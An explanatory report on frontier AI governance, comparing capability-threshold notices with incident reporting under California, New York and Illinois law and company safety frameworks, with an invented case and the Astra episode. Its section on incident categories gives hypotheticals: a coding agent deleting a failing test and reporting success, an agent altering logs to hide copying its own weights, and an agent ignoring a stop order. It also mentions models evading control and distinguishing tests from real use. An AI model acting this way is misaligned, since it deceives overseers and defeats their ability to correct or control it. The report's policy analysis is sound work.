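# Advance Warning of Dangerous AI Capabilities and After-the-Fact Incident Reporting

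## From a dangerous ability to a harmful event: where a report can be triggered

Governments depend largely on AI developers to tell them when an AI model is dangerous. A developer can warn officials, before anyone is harmed, that a model has become able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, or it can report a harmful event after it happens. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that healthcare, finance and aviation have long-standing reporting practices. The practice is new for advanced AI. California enacted a law with a reporting duty in September 2025, and New York and Illinois now have laws on the same subjects. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

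*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, reports that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software weaknesses and accessed outside databases without permission. Officials still face what the guide calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Although a report of harm is based on facts, it comes too late for the people already hurt, whereas an earlier warning about an ability leaves a good deal to guesswork.

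Anyone drafting a reporting rule therefore has to judge how much time each kind of report gives a government to act and how easily outsiders can check it. Legislators have mostly based their rules on events, while companies have based their own policies on abilities, and it is not obvious why they differ.

### Models, tests and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day, able to handle many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. Lawyers need a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training.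 Under the bill, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that high-risk models may need less computing power than people once believed, and that many large models may be harmless. The Forum would use computing power only as a first filter. California's Department of Technology must review the legal definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

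An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For hacking, testers may set the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to find hidden information or get past a defence. For biology, they may run an uplift study, which compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only the internet. A model might do more than a test shows if the testers used better prompting or tools or put in more effort, and this difference is called the elicitation gap. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, and that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

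A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons or a limit on who may use the model.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It sets thresholds, which are levels fixed in advance at which the developer has to look more closely, tighten security or hold back a release. In principle, a developer could base a threshold on estimated risk, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But those regulators have accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have little of either. Most frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, which describe a level of ability. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making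 a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

The Forum concedes that a capability threshold is an indirect measure of risk, since it leaves out how people will use the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly says that frameworks often do not explicitly connect abilities to their possible real-world effects. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by then, and many of the measures in them were voluntary. California has since required developers with revenues above $500 million a year to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still choose their own thresholds.

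### The chain of steps

A threshold marks one moment in a longer sequence, which runs from a dangerous ability to a known harm:

1. A model acquires a dangerous ability.
2. A test detects the ability.
3. People inside the company gain access to the model.
4. People outside the company gain access.
5. Someone misuses the model, or the model acts against its instructions.
6. Harm follows.
7. Someone discovers the harm and connects it with the model.

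Real cases don't always follow the list neatly. Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it, and Mehta (2026) observes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that internal deployments involve the most capable versions and are among the least governed. Staff may be using a model before testing is finished. A model that acts against its instructions inside the company can do damage without any outsider having used it. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, people may learn of it only when it causes harm.

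A developer can also deliberately lengthen the time between a dangerous ability and a harmful event. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was holding back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. If officials receive a warning when such a delay begins, they have at least the length of the delay to prepare.

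### The two reports

A capability notice is a report that a developer makes to government because a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold, whether or not any harm has occurred. An incident report is one the developer makes because an event has happened. The two have different triggers but may contain the same information. An incident report may describe at length what the model can do, but it is still an incident report because the event prompted the developer to send it.

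The capability notice comes at the detection step of the chain, since nobody can report an ability that nobody has noticed. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, would still have developers give notice before a model reaches the threshold, by sharing the precursors of a high-impact ability as soon as they identify them and before release. The words "may have reached" also allow notice before the threshold is confirmed, which matters because tests often end without a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A trigger that required proof would have missed those models. Many company frameworks already promise capability notices in some form. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives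 the basic argument for them, which is that regulators who know in advance that a model is nearing a dangerous level have time to prepare for incidents.

An incident report normally comes at the end of this sequence, after the event is discovered. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report can be required before anyone is hurt, because the definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

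In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes "AI incidents" (actual harms) from "AI hazards" (potential dangers). A dangerous ability would be one sort of hazard. A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, would be another, but because it is an event, it could trigger an incident report if a law required one. Kolt and colleagues, in their list of what developers could report to governments, give dangerous capabilities one entry and put harms and near misses together in another. They also found that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. A government relying on such records would have nowhere to file a capability notice.

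### Information sharing, incident response and system cards

Safety information also moves by other routes, which people often run together with these reports. The clearest attempt to separate them is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of 12 May 2026 with this comparison:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
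|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

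A company's engineers are responding when they cut off a hacker's account, its lawyers are reporting when they file a form with the state, and its researchers are sharing when they tell colleagues at a rival firm about a new trick for getting past filters.

The Forum does not treat capability notices as a separate category. It mentions that a developer may brief a government agency on a novel capability, but counts this as information sharing, which is voluntary, may be informal, and depends on what both sides find useful. It would leave most near misses and early-warning signs to the same voluntary channels. Under a binding rule, a capability notice would have a defined trigger and go only from developer to authority, as an incident report does, but it would be sent before the harm.

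The source of the table matters because the Forum is the developers' own body. Its members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, are the firms that a compulsory capability notice would bind. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement among them that already covers advances in capability. In its slides for a 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum states that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its reasons for the division are still worth considering. It argues that companies that fear penalties will share less, and that too broad a trigger makes serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. Mehta, who wants far more government involvement than the Forum does, similarly starts from the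 premise that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it.

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes about a model, covering such things as its intended uses, test results and safety features. In California, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model, and it may do so in a system card. Release triggers this publication and anyone can read it, so an official who first learns of a dangerous ability there learns of it no sooner than a criminal does. The developer may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. This summary is normally due every three months, regardless of what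 tests find in the meantime.

### One invented model

An imaginary Californian developer finishes training a model, Tern, on 1 March, and its engineers start using Tern to write code the same week. On 10 March the company's evaluators test Tern on a mock-up of an electricity company's network. Tern breaks in unaided and reaches the software that controls the switches, which puts it over the cyberattack threshold in the developer's framework.

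Under a rule with a capability trigger, the company notifies officials, say on 12 March. The notice tells them that Tern can take over a power network in a test, how the testers established this, who inside the company is using the model, and which safeguards the company plans before release. Officials cannot learn who will misuse Tern, because nobody has misused it yet. They can ask for a demonstration and press electricity companies to fix the kind of weakness Tern exploited. Under a rule with only an incident trigger, officials receive no notice in March, because no incident has occurred.

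The company releases Tern on 1 May with filters against hacking requests, and a system card with a short account of the March result. On 9 June a criminal gang finds wording that gets past the filters and sets Tern to attack a regional electricity company unattended. For cyberattacks, the Californian definition includes only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The power fails on 20 June, and 60 people die or suffer serious injuries. Investigators suspect the gang, but not that it used Tern. Tern's developer matches its usage logs to the attack on 2 July, so its 15-day reporting deadline is 17 July. The state's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

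Lead time is the number of days between a government's receiving a report and the harm that the report could help prevent. For the June blackout, the capability notice has a lead time of 100 days, while the incident report has none because it came 27 days after the power failed. If the gang plans to attack a second electricity company on 5 August, however, the incident report has a lead time of 19 days for that attack. It can also include details that no one knew in March, such as the wording that got past the filters and the kind of target the gang prefers. If the logs on 2 July show that the gang is already inside the second company's network and that lives are at immediate risk, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

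Small changes to the story would have prevented one report or the other. Had the evaluators given Tern poorer tools on 10 March, it might have failed the test, and then no notice would have gone out, but the blackout and the incident report would still have followed. Had the electricity company thrown the intruders out on 19 June, the attack would have been a near miss and California's reporting duty would not have applied. Tern would have been just as dangerous, but only officials who had the March notice or had read the system card closely would have known.

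## Notices triggered by a capability threshold

In the imaginary case, a rule required Tern's developer to notify officials in March. OpenAI reached much the same point with a real model, Astra, in August 2026, but had to decide for itself what to tell the government. By then its staff had written a capability threshold, tested Astra against it and judged the result. If they had chosen differently at any of these stages, there could have been nothing to report.

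### From threshold to notice

Developers write their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area this way only if it meets five criteria, including that testers can measure the ability and that nobody could cause the harm with existing tools. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the reasoning that connects each ability to a severe harm.

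Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. Between April and July 2026, the company reworded its thresholds three times, twice for AI research and once for novel chemical and biological weapons. It commits to publishing each version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see when a threshold changes, though they cannot block the change.

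Staff then test the model. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, experts run slower tests, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, but it tests a model still in development only if its own forecasts point to a severe risk. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff assess each new frontier model before its first external release. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, so that a model is less likely to reach a dangerous level unnoticed between assessments. Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests would show whether a model has reached a threshold, because it thinks the technology is changing too fast. All three companies therefore choose when and how thoroughly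 to test their models, and if they test late or with little effort, they may find nothing to report.

Even a good test rarely settles whether a model has met the threshold. OpenAI's testers put their results in a Capabilities Report. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. It recommends safeguards to company leaders, who may reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board. They need the board's approval only when the company's case relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

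xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, depend far more on numerical benchmarks than most companies do, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Benchmark scores leave less room for judgement and dispute, although each company still picks the benchmark and the pass mark.

### What companies have committed to tell governments

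A company can set a capability threshold without agreeing to tell anyone when a model reaches it. METR found such thresholds in the policies of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its members, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But whether a government hears of a finding depends on a separate clause, and the clauses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are much weaker than the word "promise" suggests.

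| Company and document | Trigger for telling government | Recipient | Deadline | Promised or intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None based on a threshold | None named | None | Neither |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | None based on a threshold | None named | None | Neither |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | An incident that the law makes reportable | The authority the law names | The one the law sets | Promised, for incidents only |
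| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical level reached, with an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | None | Intended |

None of the three companies promises to notify a government when a model reaches a capability threshold, and only Google DeepMind says it intends to. Its wording has hardly changed since Google DeepMind (2025) announced an earlier version of the framework and said it would "aim to share information". Under the clause, this information may include test results and plans for safeguards, but the company would weigh confidentiality and its own proprietary interests before sharing any of it.

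Google DeepMind's clause applies only if the model has reached a critical level and the risk is also "unmitigated". Under this clause, Tern's developer might have decided in March that keeping Tern inside the company was enough protection, and then it would have had no reason to notify anyone. A trigger based on capability alone would have required a notice whatever the company thought of its safeguards. The difference grows when several developers reach the same level. In judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do, so the second company to build a dangerous model could have less reason to tell officials than the first.

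OpenAI keeps its legal obligations and its own policy in separate documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and that document's section on external reporting covers incidents. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to publishing information about test results for major releases and to working with outside testers where feasible.

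Anthropic also relies mainly on publication. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The 30-day rule covers risks from automated research and from models that act against their instructions, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous only because criminals could use it for hacking, as Tern was. Anthropic comes closest to a notice on novel chemical and biological weapons. It says it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them. Officials would learn about the general threat, but not necessarily that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

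A company can brief officials without having promised to, and commercial pressure may lead it to abandon a firm promise. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it no longer wanted to bind itself to safeguards that its competitors might ignore. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. By that reasoning, "aim to share" is at least candid. But a government cannot plan around it, because if no notice arrives, officials cannot tell whether there was no dangerous model or the company chose not to notify them.

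### "Cannot rule out"

A trigger can be precautionary, requiring the company to act when it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. Unless staff have good evidence that the model falls short, they must treat it as dangerous.

OpenAI explains that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence that they had. It did so because some tests can rule out a dangerous ability but cannot confirm it. For example, a model that cannot break into a deliberately weak practice network will almost certainly fail against a well-defended bank, but one that succeeds may or may not be able to attack the bank, and finding out takes longer.

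The drawback is that as models improve, fewer tests can rule out that they have crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already addressed the problem when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, by committing to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Judging that one model is more capable than another is much easier than judging that a model falls short of a threshold. A notice rule based on the same comparison would send officials more reports, including some about models that turn out to be harmless.

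Google DeepMind uses the precautionary form in one of its definitions. A model reaches the level for "stealth and situational awareness" when the company cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. But this is a "tracked" level, which is lower than a critical one, and Google DeepMind intends to inform governments only about critical levels. A finding that a model had reached the tracked level would lead to more safeguards inside the company, but the clause on governments would not apply.

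### Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. Until August 2026 OpenAI had placed no model above High.

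In early August, tests of Astra, a model then in development, showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a later OpenAI post, dates the decision to 7 August. The discrepancy had no consequences in this case, but under a 24-hour deadline it could determine whether a notice was late.

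The company announced stricter security for the model, including isolated test environments, less access to networks and tools, and better protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but let work that met them continue. By 18 August, some training and testing was going ahead, while a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. The company was moving safety research into the new environments first.

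A wider pause, prompted by a security breach, overlapped with this one. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some training for Astra, to strengthen its infrastructure. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Most of the lost training time therefore resulted from the breach, and the finding about Astra's abilities added narrower restrictions.

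It is debatable whether OpenAI did what its own framework required. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced new controls on the day it published the finding and continued the work that met them. This could be read as meeting the condition or as a failure to halt fully, and because OpenAI interprets its own policy, it did not need any outsider to agree. For California's law, OpenAI designates its other framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which describes the same level of hacking ability in almost the same words but does not require development to halt there. In 2025 OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI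 still described the update as something it would do.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence had grown a good deal in 26 days. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. In the process it discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

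OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra and disclosed the Critical rating at the start of the system card.

Very little is public about what the government knew. In Axios' story on the August announcement, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, an unnamed White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Neither that article nor OpenAI's three posts say which agency or person OpenAI informed, or when. The official mentioned the plan to delay, not the test results behind it, and officials may have learned of the plan days before the public or on the same morning. OpenAI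 also wrote on 7 August that it "will work with" government agencies on testing the model, without naming any. Its 1 September account does not mention the government.

The official's word "voluntarily" is consistent with OpenAI's frameworks, which contain no promise that would have required the company to do this. It was also unclear whom a company should contact. The administration was still working on a process for examining models before release, and had briefed selected companies on it that week. Axios listed open questions about the process, including how companies should approach the government and who would have access to the models.

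Google DeepMind's clause, read literally, might not have required a notice about Astra on either 7 August or 1 September, because one of its two conditions was arguably missing on each date. On 7 August OpenAI's new safeguards were unfinished, so the risk was plausibly unmitigated, but the company was uncertain about Astra's abilities and had not established that the model had reached the critical level. By 1 September it had established the ability, but it had also decided that its safeguards were sufficient. A trigger in the "cannot rule out" form, with no condition about safeguards, would have required a notice on 6 August.

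### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

A trigger can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate AI research, because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Dramatically faster AI progress would also meet the threshold, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and the trend looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

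Doubling here means as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so achieving that in one year would meet the test. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold is also not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

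On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. If the policy had covered only observed acceleration, Anthropic would not yet have had a finding to announce.

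Other companies rely more on what has already happened. At Google DeepMind, the comparable level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" with a substantial effect on progress. OpenAI combines both approaches. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is met either when the company has an AI agent better than any human research scientist, which it calls a leading indicator, or when a full generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time the second indicator is visible, faster research has already been producing stronger models for several months.

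A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test because the model may not exist yet. A company selling shares also has a reason to describe rapid progress, even though the law punishes misleading statements to investors. The filing put the statement before a federal agency, but that agency protects investors and has no particular role in AI safety. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report that covers such a model if the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy does not provide for separate notice to the government.

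### Coordinated disclosure

The fullest design for capability notices predates these events. In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a system of Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities for the United States, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. "Dual-use" refers to abilities that serve both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software. They modelled the system loosely on how security researchers privately report a flaw so that the software's maker can fix it before criminals learn of it.

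The system has three roles. The finder is whoever discovers the ability, which may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, a government tester, or an independent researcher who tries out the model after release. The finder reports to a coordinator, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders. The coordinator would preferably be a US government office with technical staff and strong security. Defenders are those who can do something about the danger, such as the agency responsible for protecting infrastructure, the developer, or companies that make DNA to order.

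The proposal describes a hypothetical case. Partway through training a model, a developer finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure, and reports this to the coordinator. The coordinator alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the lead federal agency for such threats, which checks the result and informs the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, and over the following months agencies use the model to find weaknesses in power, water and other systems so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

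This good outcome depends on defenders having a head start, which they lose if attackers know about the ability and can get a model that has it. The researchers therefore wanted news of an ability to be shared in a fixed order, with the public told late.

They also listed reasons why reports might never arrive. Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets. A tester who gets a model to reveal classified information about nuclear weapons could be committing a crime, and evaluators may have signed nondisclosure agreements. The proposal would have Congress create the coordinator, strengthen the duty to report, and clear up the legal risks. It would also have each developer publish a procedure for outside researchers to report findings. The proposal would matter a great deal when a company decides whether a model has met a threshold, because an evaluator who disagreed could go directly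 to the coordinator.

At the time, an executive order already required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. The researchers thought the order's legal basis was shaky and that the department was poorly placed to pass the information to other agencies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A weakness of the proposal was its assumption that good tests for dangerous abilities would exist. Many of the experts also complained that definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague, which could lead companies to report everything for fear of punishment, or too little for fear that the law would not protect them.

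Astra would have suited coordinated disclosure well, because OpenAI was the finder, the model was unreleased, and the ability was of the kind in the imaginary case. The report of 6 August would have gone to a single federal office, which would have chosen the defenders and given them the details before the public was told. Instead OpenAI published the finding within a day, so attackers learned that such a model existed at the same time as most of the people who would have to defend against it. Attackers still could not use Astra, which left defenders some time. It is not publicly known whether any agency used that time to find and repair weaknesses before the release.

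## Reports triggered by an incident

When OpenAI concluded in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, California's incident rule did not require it to report this. The rule applies only after a death or injury, property damage of more than a billion dollars, or a model deceiving its own developer in a dangerous way, so even an alarming test result does not trigger it.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm DWT, calls the result a de facto national standard because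 developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. Some summaries of these laws get details wrong. For instance, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's casualty threshold as 100 people, but the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets it at more than 50, as in the other two states.

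### The four categories of critical safety incident

The shared definition covers interference with a model's weights, mass harm, loss of control, and deception of the developer. Only deception can be reportable before any harm occurs, and it must meet several conditions at once.

In the weights category, a critical safety incident requires that someone gained unauthorized access to the weights, altered them or copied them out, and that death or bodily injury resulted. A single minor injury is enough. Theft alone is not, even if the thief is a hostile government. The reporting clock therefore does not start until somebody is hurt, which may be months after the developer learns of the theft. By then the thief is probably running the model on private computers, where the developer has no logs, so the developer may never connect the injury with its model. Getting past a model's filters through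 the ordinary chat window does not count as access to the weights.

The mass-harm category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Besides more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, this requires the model to have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
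- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal directs a model closely through a hack and approves each step, that human oversight takes the attack outside the definition, but a weapons project can be covered even if the same criminal is fully in charge of it. Ten separate attacks with ten victims each would not count as one incident. "Property" includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count towards the billion dollars. New York's act expressly excludes a fall in a company's share price, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists a similar exemption among the changes to California's bill.

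None of the three laws settles whether the harm itself has to exceed 50 casualties. The natural reading is that it does, since a risk of mass casualties has not materialized until there are mass casualties. But a lawyer could argue that the harm from an attack that injured 12 people, and might easily have injured 500, also came from a catastrophic risk.

The third kind of event is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Again, one injury is enough, and there is no minimum amount of damage. The laws do not define loss of control. An AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop and shuts down a hospital's ventilators would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that merely makes a bad mistake, or one that obeys a malicious user against its developer's wishes.

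Deception by a model can be reportable even if it injures no one. The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer, not just a customer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, so developers can run tests that try to elicit deception without reporting each success. The manner of the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the 50-casualty and billion-dollar thresholds apply here to possible harm.

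Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and tells the company's engineers that everything passed. It has deceived its developer and perhaps defeated a form of monitoring, but it has not materially increased the risk of a mass-casualty event, so the company does not have to report the incident. If the agent instead altered its activity log to hide that it was copying its own weights to an outside server, the case for reporting would be strong. Many real episodes will fall between these two, and the developer is the first to decide whether the risk has increased materially.

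In all three laws, the term "catastrophic risk" excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source that is not another AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute. Because these exclusions are attached to that term, they limit only the mass-harm and deception categories. As the laws are worded, a lawful military operation in which a model helped to kill 60 people would be outside the mass-harm category, but a model that escaped its operators' control and injured one soldier would still be reportable as a loss of control.

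The text might have been broader, because the Assembly's analysis records that legislators cut some categories back to events that actually result in harm.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The table is based on AGORA's copy of the California law, the New York act, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, along with Levi and colleagues' account of what the governor signed.

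| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Any frontier developer |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
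| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short plain statement, whether it involved internal use | Same | Date, reasons and statement; the state's form also covers internal use |
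| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The reporting duty covers developers with little revenue as well as large ones, but it does not extend to companies that only use or host other developers' models, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. A hospital whose AI system injures a patient has no duty to report it under these laws, but may use the public reporting channel that each state must provide.

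When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, whereas New York also requires one when a company reasonably believes an incident has taken place. In the invented Tern example, it was on 2 July that the developer matched the model's logs to a blackout. If an analyst there had noticed on 28 June that one customer's account was sending commands to the electricity company's network just before the power failed, the company might well have had reason to believe an incident had taken place. New York's deadline would then have been 1 July, a day before the company had proof, and California's would have been 17 July.

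A shorter deadline means a less complete report. All three states let developers amend a report when they learn more, so developers don't have to wait for complete information before filing. DWT advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline.

The 24-hour rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred that puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. If a developer learns that a terrorist group has stolen its model's weights and plans to use them tomorrow, nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading the rule does not apply. Any sensible company would still call the police, but on that reading the statute would not require it to.

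The laws require little information in a report. The developer does not have to explain how the model got past its safeguards, whether other customers could do the same, or how the developer has responded. The state must review the report and may share it with other parts of government, but none of the three laws requires the state to warn possible targets. All three exempt the reports from public-records requests.

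The penalties apply to fewer companies than the reporting duties do. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under those provisions for failing to do so. California also penalizes only large developers, by up to $1 million per violation.

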